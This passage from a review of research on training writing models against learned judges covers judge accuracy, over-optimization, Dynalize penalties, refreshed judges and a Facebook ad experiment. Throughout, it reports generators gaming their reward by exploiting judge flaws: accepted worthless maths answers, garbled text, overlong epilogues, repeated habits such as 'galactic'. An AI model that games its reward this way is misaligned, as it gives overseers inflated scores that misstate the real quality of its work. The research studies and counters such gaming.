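| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 8 billion, written verdicts | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Training with the judge that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst generator. Late in training, that judge's scores for four responses to the same question had a standard deviation of only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Xie and colleagues suggest that scores this similar gave the generator too little to learn from. But the scores were all close to the maximum, so the generator may already have learned to get high scores without answering well. GPT-4o gave zero to one of the generator's responses, which was full of repeated stray formatting. The comparison uses one training run per judge.

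A better judge sometimes has nothing to teach because the generator's answers are equally good. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a generator answered each question eight times, and in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. An accurate judge gives the answers in such a group nearly equal scores. Stories are rarely tied in this way, but a judge faces a similar problem when a generator writes eight versions of the same story.

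### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same training formula to work out which of a judge's errors do harm. An undeserved top score is dangerous. A wrong score for a draft the generator hardly ever writes makes little difference, because the formula multiplies each score by the draft's probability. This holds only for scores with fixed limits, so it doesn't rule out harm from the heavy-tailed errors described earlier.

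Shang and colleagues also found that scoring a competent draft too low can help the generator learn. Suppose the three drafts deserve scores of −1, 0.8 and 1. An accurate judge then raises the weight of the competent draft by 0.32 and that of the excellent one by only 0.13, because the generator writes the competent draft three times as often. Training first makes the generator competent, and by then it may write too few excellent drafts to learn from. If the judge wrongly gives the competent draft −1, that draft's weight falls by 0.06 and the excellent draft's rises by 0.18. Shang and colleagues prove that in such cases an accurate judge can delay the generator's progress arbitrarily long.

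They tested a related prediction by training a small model to meet requirements such as starting with a verb, two at a time. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half credit for meeting either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas giving credit only for meeting both taught it both. The reverse also happened with some pairs.

A judge that scores competent, conventional stories too highly might likewise keep a generator stuck at that level. Scoring those stories harshly would help only if the generator already wrote some excellent stories.

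### Which flaw a generator exploits first

Every judge has some flaws, and a buyer would like to know which ones the generator will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with seven judges that marked answers to mathematics problems. They chose 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, they measured how often the generator produced each kind, $p$, and how often the judge accepted it, $f$. The generator wrote 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewards for each kind was

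$$256 \times p \times f$$

A worthless answer that the generator writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of the time earns about 2.0 rewards per step. Another that the generator writes only 0.3% of the time, but the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 0.7. The formula predicts that the generator will exploit the more common answer first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

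The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest product. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In five, the first flaw was neither the one the generator produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often.

A judge's static accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while another with 0.933 was exploited in one of three. The more accurate judge was a version of the other with extra training in checking answers, but it accepted one kind of worthless answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. No judge was exploited on easy problems. On hard problems, most honest attempts failed, so a worthless answer that the judge accepted stood out from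 its group and changed the generator about 2.6 times as much as it did on easy problems.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws, because the generator almost never produced them on its own. In the main runs, they replaced about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the generator with worthless answers. Control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. In six further runs, they planted only two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and their recorded predictions were all correct. However, the product predicts only the first flaw. In some runs, another flaw, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it.

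An answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong, but an artifact in a story raises the judge's score by some amount, so the natural counterpart of the product is how often the generator writes the artifact multiplied by how much the judge overrates it. Suppose a clichéd ending appears in 30% of drafts and the judge overrates it by 0.2 points, while a bizarre trick appears in one draft in 10,000 and gains 5 points. The products are 0.06 and 0.0005, so training should exaggerate the cliché long before it finds the trick. Best-of-N is different because it selects the trick whenever a draft contains it. This extrapolates from mathematics, but nobody would need to plant the artifact in fiction, since generators already write clichés often.

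### Whether benchmarks predict the result

The best evidence for static accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and the judge must usually pick one good response out of four. They also had 113 judges choose among 16 responses by the same generator, mostly on mathematics, programming, reasoning and factual questions. A judge's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

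The result was weaker when Malik and colleagues trained a generator against 17 of the judges. The lowest-scoring judges produced worse generators, but judges scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers produced poor generators because they were built from a different model than the generator or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise copying a top judge's recipe instead of using the judge itself.

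Shang and colleagues trained four generators against 13 judges each, again with ArmoRM as the measure of quality. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and the gain in quality was sometimes negative, and it stayed below 0.4 even after they stopped counting errors that were probably harmless. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the gain better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on individual users' preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. The figures seem to come from only six judges.

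*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. A generator trained against the first judge kept improving, while one trained against the second collapsed, although the scores the judges gave rose in both cases. The second judge had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had bad reasons, compared with 40% for the first judge. These figures depend on another model's assessment of the reasons, and the reasons a judge writes down may not be what determined its verdict. But it makes sense that a judge with bad reasons would train a worse generator, because the generator can raise its score by adding bullet points without making its replies more comforting.

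These findings are mostly consistent with each other. Benchmarks help with rejecting bad judges and choosing one for best-of-N, but they are little help in predicting which of several decent judges will be the best teacher. RewardBench 2 mainly tests facts, mathematics, safety and instruction following, so it is even less useful for choosing a judge of fiction.

### What to measure before choosing a judge

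Under the ideal form of training described earlier, which multiplies each draft's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, a small amount of training raises average quality by about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_q$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality across the generator's drafts for one prompt, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the scores (the square root of the reward variance), and $\sigma_q$ is the spread of quality. If the three drafts in the earlier example have qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, $\rho$ is 1 for judge A and 0.63 for judge B. But judge B's scores are 42 times as spread out, so quality rises about 27 times as fast with judge B as with judge A. If the training program divides scores by their spread, $\sigma_r$ drops out of the formula and $\rho$ matters most.

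A buyer can estimate all of these by taking many prompts, generating about a dozen drafts for each with the generator they plan to train, and asking the readers they want to please to rate the drafts. The buyer has to calculate the correlation within each prompt, because a judge that has only learned that ghost stories are popular may look accurate across prompts but can't help a generator write a better ghost story. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also recommends testing how well a judge picks the best of the buyer's own samples. In its experiments, retraining a judge on a generator's checked outputs improved the judge's choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

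The buyer should also check how much of the spread in scores is noise, for example by renaming a character and scoring the story again. If renaming changes the score as much as switching to a different draft does, the spread is no use for teaching. To look for flaws that the judge rewards, the buyer can list the habits readers complain about, count how often each appears in the drafts, and add each one to otherwise unchanged stories to see how much the score rises. Multiplying each habit's frequency by its score increase shows which habits to correct before training, starting with the highest results.

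A short trial run is still needed, in which readers compare stories from before and after training without knowing which is which. They should do this at several points in training, because quality can peak early. In the LitBench experiment, a generator trained against a thinking judge peaked at 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. That was below the 542 of a generator trained against the same judge model before that model had learned from any story pairs. About 400 independent comparisons at each point would measure the trained generator's win rate to within five percentage points.

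## What story-writing models learn from a judge

Testing claim (c) on fiction requires training a story-writing model against a judge and then assessing its stories by some other standard, which several teams have done. The stories typically improve at first. How long they keep improving depends on what the judge learned from and whether anyone corrects the judge as the stories change.

### What the LitBench judge had read

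The most detailed of these tests used a judge that Fein and colleagues trained on votes from r/WritingPrompts. It picks the more popular of two human-written stories 78% of the time. The forum has 18.9 million subscribers and over a million stories, so they could discard most of the data. Doing so helped, as small judges trained on less strictly filtered data, with at least nine times as many pairs, plateaued at 65% to 70% accuracy.

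Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what the votes rewarded. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke, as in a story about a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Many of the losers were dry or hard to follow, but bad grammar and incoherence usually did not distinguish them from the winners.

Gaps in the judge's training data matter once a machine starts writing for the judge. People who post stories on a forum rarely switch to another alphabet mid-sentence, so the judge learned little from the votes about how bad that is. Fein and colleagues also dropped stories of more than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so the training data included no 3,000-word stories that go on too long.

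### A hundred thousand stories for one judge

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, against this judge for 200 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 LitBench prompts, or about 100,000 stories in total. To measure quality independently of the judge, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, for which each saved copy of the model writes 96 stories. Another language model, GLM 5.2, scores every story on 22 criteria, nine of which are faults, and the average is reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

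The judge's score kept rising. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and had dropped to 54.8 by the last step.

Part of that drop could be chance, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. But something had clearly gone wrong with the stories. By the end of training, almost all the stories the generator wrote for 971 prompts it had not trained on contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about.

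The generator also writes reasoning notes before it starts a story, and the judge never sees them. The share of these notes that named r/WritingPrompts, where the prompts come from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues cite this as evidence that habits can spread to text that nobody scores. Naming the forum may also have been useful, because it probably makes the text that follows more like a popular post there, and the judge scores popular posts highly.

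### Penalties that change during training

Their remedy, called Dynalize, leaves the judge alone and subtracts points for particular bad habits. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, along with the judge's scores. It looks for flaws in the stories that scored above the average for their prompt, because training is about to make those stories more common. If it finds the same flaw under at least two prompts, it can add that flaw to a list, one at a time, described so that a checker can spot it in a single story. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and the reward becomes

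$$r(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and $n$ is the number of listed flaws in the story. In the Bradley–Terry formula, half a point is the difference between an even contest and a 62% chance of winning, so one flaw costs a moderate amount and four cost a lot. A flaw leaves the list when the sampled stories no longer contain it.

GLM 5.2 listed 15 flaws during the run. The first, at step 10, was dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself. It added garbled text at step 15, including stray Chinese characters in mid-sentence, and excessive length at step 25. It listed length twice more, describing stories of over 2,000 or 2,500 words that ran through several epilogues. The judge had little chance to learn about garbled text or stories of that length from the LitBench pairs.

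Other flaws look like exaggerations of what Reddit's voters enjoyed. Twists helped human stories win, and by step 180 GLM 5.2 was listing piled-up revelations as a flaw. In one common twist, a hero's guilty secret turned out to have saved many lives. The list also included villains who reform after a short speech, and stakes that rise until only a sheep prevents the destruction of a continent.

| Training | Judge's score, steps 150–200 | Benchmark, peak | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Benchmark, step 200 |
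|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Judge with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The judge and the benchmark rank the two generators in opposite orders. The first generator leads by 1.26 points on the judge's scores, which by the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that its story would beat one from the second about 78% of the time. On the benchmark, the second generator leads by nearly five points.

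Few editors would object to a method that removes garbled text and extra epilogues, but it is less clear that readers would agree with the benchmark scores, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark. Training removed things that GLM 5.2 had penalized, so the scores would probably have risen somewhat even if readers noticed no difference. Baldo and colleagues also ran the method on a chatbot for mental health counselling, where two other language models rescored the conversations and agreed with GLM 5.2. They report no such check for the stories, and no people rated the results of either experiment.

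### A patched judge and its new weaknesses

Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the judge, though only for counselling, where it had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. Training the generator against this judge had produced long replies with several questions at once, and about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The researchers used these replies to build about 15,000 new pairs, in which the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and the other had at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 or so, retrained the judge and trained the generator again.

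The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the new judge's score kept climbing. The flaws that GLM 5.2 found in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones. One was the opposite of the old wordiness, with the generator ending a conversation on a single word such as "Night." The usual test of a judge would not have revealed the problem, because the new judge's accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the old one.

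One reason is that the new pairs covered only flaws the generator had already shown. Once those flaws stopped raising its scores, the generator could move on to others, and by then the judge was frozen again. Another reason is that the pairs contained no new verdicts from psychologists. The preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old judge, so its other mistakes probably carried over to the new one.

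### A weak judge and a stand-in expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) repeatedly refresh the judge with new verdicts from the source that defines quality. Their small-scale experiment models the common problem of a few experts supervising a system that writes far more than they can read. The generator is Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. In place of a human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 critiques stories and scores them from 0 to 100. Its instructions emphasise coherence and technique and discourage clichés, explicit philosophising and overwrought prose. The judge used for routine scoring is also Qwen3-8B, with the same instructions.

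Ye and Benton first trained the generator directly on the expert's scores, which took about 150,000 gradings and raised the expert's average rating of its stories by 39 points. They treat this gain as the most that training could achieve, and report other results as a share of it. Training against the weak judge alone achieved 8% of that gain, or about 3 points, before the expert's ratings began to fall. Even for that, they needed the expert to check occasionally to know when to stop.

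One way to improve the weak judge is to rewrite its instructions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert grades a sample of the generator's stories, and the same strong model turns ten of the critiques into a detailed marking scheme. They produce 20 such schemes and keep the three that best match the expert's scores.
2. The generator trains for 50 steps against the weak judge, which now uses those schemes.
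3. The expert grades 100 new stories.
4. If its scores have not clearly dropped, training continues. If they have, the judge gets new schemes based on fresh critiques.

With about 3,000 gradings, this recovered up to 35% of the gap. Most of the gain came early, and later rewrites added little.

Fine-tuning the weak judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. The judge received new critiques and scores at fixed intervals, whether or not its own scores had drifted from the expert's. In the version with the fewest gradings, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps. This recovered about 80% of the gap, or about 31 points, with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. A version that began with 20,000 gradings recovered the whole gap with three times fewer gradings than direct training.

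At ten minutes per critique, a human expert would need about twelve years of full-time work to write 150,000. A twentieth of that number would take seven or eight months, which a company could plausibly pay for.

The written critiques mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained a judge to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as in the most expensive version, over-optimization began within 200 steps of every refresh. A judge trained on only the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This seems to conflict with the LitBench results, where training judges to write out reasons lowered their accuracy. But those reasons came from GPT-4.1 explaining other people's votes, whereas here the same model produced both the critiques and the scores.

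Ye and Benton also saved the judge from each round and trained a new generator against each saved copy, this time without refreshing the judge. Generators trained against the second- and third-round judges recovered the whole gap, but the one trained against the first judge, which had learned only from the untrained generator's stories, did not. The judges all agreed with the expert about equally well on those stories, so a test on them would not have shown which judge would train a better generator.

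This looks like the kind of one-off repair that failed in the counselling experiment. The difference may be that Opus 4.1 gave new verdicts on whole samples of later stories, good and bad, while the added counselling pairs only taught the judge to avoid a list of flaws. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison is loose.

Another result qualifies the earlier advice about choosing a judge. Ye and Benton used the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's to estimate how much each stretch of training should help. The estimates nearly always predicted improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which a formula based on small changes cannot predict. The correlation was still useful for choosing between judges built in the same way, though measuring it well took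 about a thousand gradings.

In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety research and a stronger Claude model graded them. The weak judge alone recovered 39% of the gap, and a refreshed judge recovered all of it with a tenth as many gradings as direct training. So the approach also works for tasks other than stories, though Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The main doubt is whether a human expert would behave like Opus 4.1, which doesn't remember earlier stories when it grades a new one.

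### Why the stories become alike

When Ye and Benton continued the direct training beyond the 39-point gain, the generator's outputs collapsed into sameness, and they decided by eye where to cut the run off. A weak judge could not have caused this, because the scores came from the expert that defined quality in the experiment. The trouble lies in what the training maximises. The expert scores each story by itself, so the average score for a prompt $x$ is

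$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of writing story $y$ and $r(x,y)$ is its score. This sum is largest when the generator always writes the one story with the highest score. A different story that is nearly as good only lowers the average.

A KL penalty preserves some variety. Suppose two endings start out equally likely and the judge scores one of them half a point higher. An ideally trained model picks the higher-scoring ending 62% of the time if the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, and over 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1. Ye and Benton used no KL penalty, which presumably made the collapse worse.

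The word "galactic" is harder to explain, because it appeared in stories for unrelated prompts. A generator uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that raises scores slightly on many prompts can spread to all of them. Perhaps Reddit's voters slightly favored space stories. A small advantage would be enough, because a habit can go from 1% of stories to 99% in 200 steps if its odds grow by just under 5% a step. The judge scores each story separately, so it wouldn't mark the habit down as it spread.

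Readers notice when a model's stories are alike. The newsletter *AI #176 Part 1* (2026) mentions someone who was impressed by the first story from Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and then saw that it kept writing similar ones. The newsletter adds that most human authors do the same. That's fair, but the repetition is easier to notice in a model, because a user can ask for ten stories in an afternoon, while a novelist's readers usually wait a year or more for the next book.

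Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of variety as a side effect of training on preferences. Models can, for example, refuse to write poems without rhymes. But the damage may not be permanent. Gwern's *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* collects attempts by various models from 2022 to 2025 to complete a poem by William Empson, and concludes that such training destroyed creativity "for a few years".

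Dynalize addresses part of the problem because GLM 5.2 reads 32 stories at a time. As Baldo and colleagues point out, one reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and the habit becomes a flaw only when most replies begin that way. A model that reads a batch can detect the pattern and write a rule against it, but only after the habit has started to spread. With penalties in place, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" at first grew just as it had without them, and stopped growing only after a rule explicitly covered that word.

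A more direct remedy would be to give each draft extra points for differing from the others in its group. This would preserve variety among stories for one prompt, but sixteen different stories could all still be galactic. It could also reward nonsense, since a garbled draft is unlike the rest.

### The same tricks in released models

Readers had already complained that stories by released models were too alike. In *hydrogen jukeboxes* (2025), nostalgebraist compared stories by DeepSeek's R1 with one by an unreleased OpenAI model that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described as good at creative writing. R1's fiction seemed flashy and literary at first, but it repeated a few tricks until they became tiresome. The OpenAI story used the same tricks, which nostalgebraist lists with many examples from both models.

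Coagulopath, a commenter whom nostalgebraist quotes, says R1 overuses "not this, but that" constructions, moves its plots so fast that no event feels important, and picks from 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats. Both models also often join something abstract to something concrete. In one story a jar of laughter shatters, and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber".

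These are close readings rather than counts, and the readers knew that a machine had written the stories. But anyone can check the examples, and several people noticed the same things independently. People disagree more about whether the stories were good. nostalgebraist thought the OpenAI story wasn't very good, while the novelist Jeanette Winterson liked it. Altman had posted only one story, so a reader could enjoy it without discovering how often the tricks recur.

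nostalgebraist does not know what causes this style but suggests "convergent evolution", meaning that any company that optimises in a simple way for human judgments of literary quality may end up with it. Scott Alexander develops the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026). He thinks both models were "likely" trained on ratings by people with little training in literature, and that a model with limited capacity and strong pressure to please such people would learn whatever impresses them for half a second, before they notice that it means nothing.

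Alexander finds a human parallel in an essay by a Kenyan writer whose English people mistake for ChatGPT's. Kenyan pupils used to sit a forty-minute composition exam that could decide which school they went to. Their teachers taught them to open with a proverb and to replace "walked" with "strode purposefully". Learning what an examiner would reward left the pupils with a style that readers outside the exam find artificial. But the writer attributes the style more to learning English as a formal school subject, which needn't involve pleasing a judge.

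Two models could also share a style without any shared taste among the people who rate stories, because they were trained by the same method or on similar text. In a comment on justismills's Substack newsletter, Coagulopath suspected that OpenAI had reused R1's training recipe, which DeepSeek had published, and added that nearly every language model trains on text written by ChatGPT.

The experiment by Baldo and colleagues supports part of the conjecture by showing that training against a judge of popular taste can make a model's fiction repetitive. But training against the LitBench judge produced stories with galaxies and epilogues rather than amber and whispers, although fake profundity appears on both lists. So the tricks probably depend on whose preferences the judge learned, which counts somewhat against the idea that every company will arrive at the same style. Researchers could test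 this by training two different models against the same judge, and one model against two different judges. If the tricks vary with the judge and not with the model, the training is causing them.

### Two studies in which people liked the results

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success with human evaluators. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories, and the training data also included pairs on which commercial language models all agreed. The judge trained on this data writes an analysis before choosing between two stories. It agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge of the same size.

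The generator was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already trained on a large amount of story-related text. It learned to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, each with an outline, a background and character profiles, and then trained against the judge. The judge can only compare, so the training program picked one draft in each group at random and gave every other draft +1 or −1 for beating it or losing to it. Li and colleagues then had annotators compare stories for 300 new prompts:

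| The trained model compared with | Preferred | Tie | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training against the judge | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained against the Bradley–Terry judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is the strongest support for claim (c) among the studies described so far. The two generators differ only in that one was trained against the judge, and people preferred its stories about four times as often as the other's. The lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is less informative, because the Qwen model had been trained on this exact task with excerpts from real novels.

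In the second row, both the training method and the judge differ. When Li and colleagues changed only the judge, people chose the story from the generator with the better judge 62.7% of the time. A judge with 54% accuracy is barely better than chance, so this result fits the earlier finding that benchmarks are good at ruling out bad judges.

Li and colleagues do not state whether the annotators knew which model had written each story, or whether any of them had also supplied verdicts for the judge. The task also fixed the characters and events in advance, which gave the generator fewer chances to repeat the same plot across stories. And because the annotators compared only two stories at a time, a model could win 72% of comparisons even if its stories repeated one another a good deal.

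Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, such as New Year wishes. Their most successful judge was a language model whose prompt they refined by having a second model write bad greetings that were hard to tell from good ones, and a third analyse the judge's mistakes. Trained evaluators, both interns and full-time employees, scored the greetings for language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content.

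For common occasions, the share of greetings that the evaluators rated "excellent" rose from 57.6% before training to 95.0% after, though a greeting needed an average of only 2 on a scale from 1 to 3 to qualify. Imitation of good greetings, without any judge, reached 90.0%. For less common occasions, such as the purchase of a new car, imitation reached 86.2% and training against the judge reached 92.4%.

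The judge rated 96.6% of the trained model's common greetings as excellent, close to the evaluators' 95.0%, so there is little sign of over-optimization. But greetings may be an easy case, because they are short and conventional and don't need to be original.

### Who judged the results

In the five experiments described so far, researchers trained a model to write stories or greetings against a judge. Only language models assessed the results in three of them: the comparison of judges that reason with judges that only answer, the LitBench experiment by Baldo and colleagues, and the experiment by Ye and Benton. People assessed the results in the other two, by Li and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, but neither group says that the assessment was blind.

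In all three experiments without human readers, the model that assessed the stories had also influenced some of the training, by labelling pairs, writing penalties or supplying critiques. This makes the improvements less convincing than the failures. GLM 5.2 was not used to train the generator that relied on the LitBench judge alone, so its unfavourable assessment of that generator's later stories is fairly independent, but it assessed the other generator more favourably after that generator had been trained with GLM 5.2's own penalties.

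The successes and failures needn't contradict each other. The language models scored stories from many points during training, so the researchers could see quality rise and then fall. The people assessed a finished version, which its developers may have saved when its stories were near their best. If Li and colleagues had trained for much longer, their annotators might have seen a decline too.

Human readers could assess several saved versions of one generator without knowing which was which. Each reader should get perhaps ten stories by the same version, written for different prompts, and say whether they would like to read an eleventh. Comparing single stories would not reveal a habit like "galactic", which is a fault only when it recurs.

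## Advertisements and research ideas: training on recorded success

Recruiting people to read the stories of every saved generator is slow and expensive. For some short texts, records already exist of how very large numbers of people responded, including whether they clicked on an advertisement or cited a paper. Researchers have trained judges on both kinds of record and then used those judges to train generators. Clicks arrive within hours, while citations take years, and only the team working on advertisements has measured how people responded to its generator's own writing.

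### Pairs of advertisements that differ only in wording

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. A bookshop owner might type "Spend your weekend with a new book!" and a language model suggests variations. The owner can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AdLlama, a new model for this tool.

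Their judge learned from older, human-written ads. Many advertisers had tried several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. In each pair of texts, the winner was the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click). Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, which gave them about 7 million pairs. Comparing texts within the same ad avoids most of the problem with box-office data, where a film's budget or fame can predict revenue whatever the script is like. But Meta's system favours the texts that do well and may show different texts to different people, so this isn't quite a randomized experiment.

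The judge scores each text under the Bradley–Terry formula. Its accuracy on new pairs was only about 57%, close to the 54% of the judge that worked poorly for training in the screenwriters' experiment by Li and colleagues. But luck must have decided many of the pairs. If people click on one text 3.1% of the time and another 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. If luck reversed a third of the labels, a judge that picked the truly better text 71% of the time would match only 57% of the labels. Nobody knows the real share of reversed labels, but random errors tend to cancel out over 7 million pairs, so the judge may have learned more than its accuracy suggests.

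The generator was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had already learned to imitate rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues trained it further to raise the judge's score, with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also penalized each token, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads.

These penalties did not prevent over-optimization. The judge's score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues responded by choosing carefully which saved version to release. They monitored training with a second judge, fitted to a different part of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts. The human check was useful because the second judge, trained on the same kind of data, probably shared some of the first one's faults.

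### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was trained from, so the two models differed only in AdLlama's training against the judge. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13% for the relative increase, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Without adjustment for the advertisers' past performance and other characteristics, the difference was larger, at 3.44% against 3.04%. Jiang and colleagues found that clicks per advertiser rose, while views didn't detectably change.

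Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they did not create more ads. This is useful evidence that the generator had learned more than a trick for attracting clicks. The judge had learned only from clicks, not from advertisers' preferences, so there is no particular reason to expect that such a trick would also please advertisers.

The extra variations could also have raised click-through a little even if they were no better on average, because Meta's system favours the texts that perform best and had more to choose from. The test can't distinguish this effect from that of better wording. The 6.7% figure also covers all of an advertiser's new ads that sought a response such as a click or purchase, including those with no machine-written text, so the effect on the ads that AdLlama wrote may have been larger.

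This is better evidence for claim (c) than any of the experiments on fiction. Training against a judge improved the outcome the judge had learned to predict, and Meta measured that outcome on people who didn't know they were evaluating a language model. But Jiang and colleagues compared AdLlama with an imitation model, and advertisers in both groups could use their own words instead. The result doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than a good copywriter, or even than the advertisers write on their own.

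### Why advertisements were a favourable case

A generator has few ways to go wrong in an ad of a few sentences, which has no plot to pace or characters to keep track of. A person had also already supplied the product, the offer and a usable first draft. The judge was trained on texts similar in length and purpose to those it would score.

Advertisers read the drafts before the public saw them and could discard any that were off topic or made a false promise. So the working system included the generator, the advertiser's taste and Meta's continuous measurement of which texts people clicked on. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future judge could give extra weight to texts that advertisers are likely to select.

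Reinforcement learning also suits advertisers because it raises the average score, and an advertiser with thousands of views benefits from a slightly higher average. Similar ads from different advertisers are also less of a problem than similar stories in a collection, because a bookshop in Ohio doesn't care whether a garage in Texas opens its ad with the same kind of question. Facebook's users might care eventually, and a ten-week test could miss a style that slowly becomes tiresome. Jiang and colleagues mention the diversity of ads as future work.

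### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with research in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define scientific taste as the ability both to judge and to propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, which combines two abilities that Kant separated. Their judge model uses the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers to predict which has more citations.

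They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept the pairs in which one paper had at least eight, and at least 30%, fewer citations than the other. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The judge was a language model that wrote out its reasons before answering. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it picked the more cited paper.

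The best version, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs and on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training pairs. Guessing would score only 25%, because Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. But in most of the test pairs, one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first set without this training.

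The judge seems to have learned more than citation patterns. It picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a leading machine-learning conference, though the test used papers from near the top and bottom of the rankings. It was also more accurate than the untrained model on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and matched by subfield and quarter of the year, so it wasn't just recognising famous people or institutions. Still, its written reasons can read like a market forecast. For one correct verdict, they included "citation momentum" and the prospect that optimization algorithms would stay relevant longer than methods for synthesising data.

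### A tournament among ideas

To train the generator, Tong and colleagues gave it the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for a follow-up idea, also written as a title and abstract. The generator wrote eight ideas for each paper. The judge then compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

A tournament solves the earlier problem of scores being too close together to be useful for training. As long as the judge's choices are consistent with one another, the eight rewards run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. But this happens even when all eight ideas are equally good and the judge is ranking them by some irrelevant difference. The average reward is also always one half, so the developers can't use it to see whether the ideas are getting better or worse.

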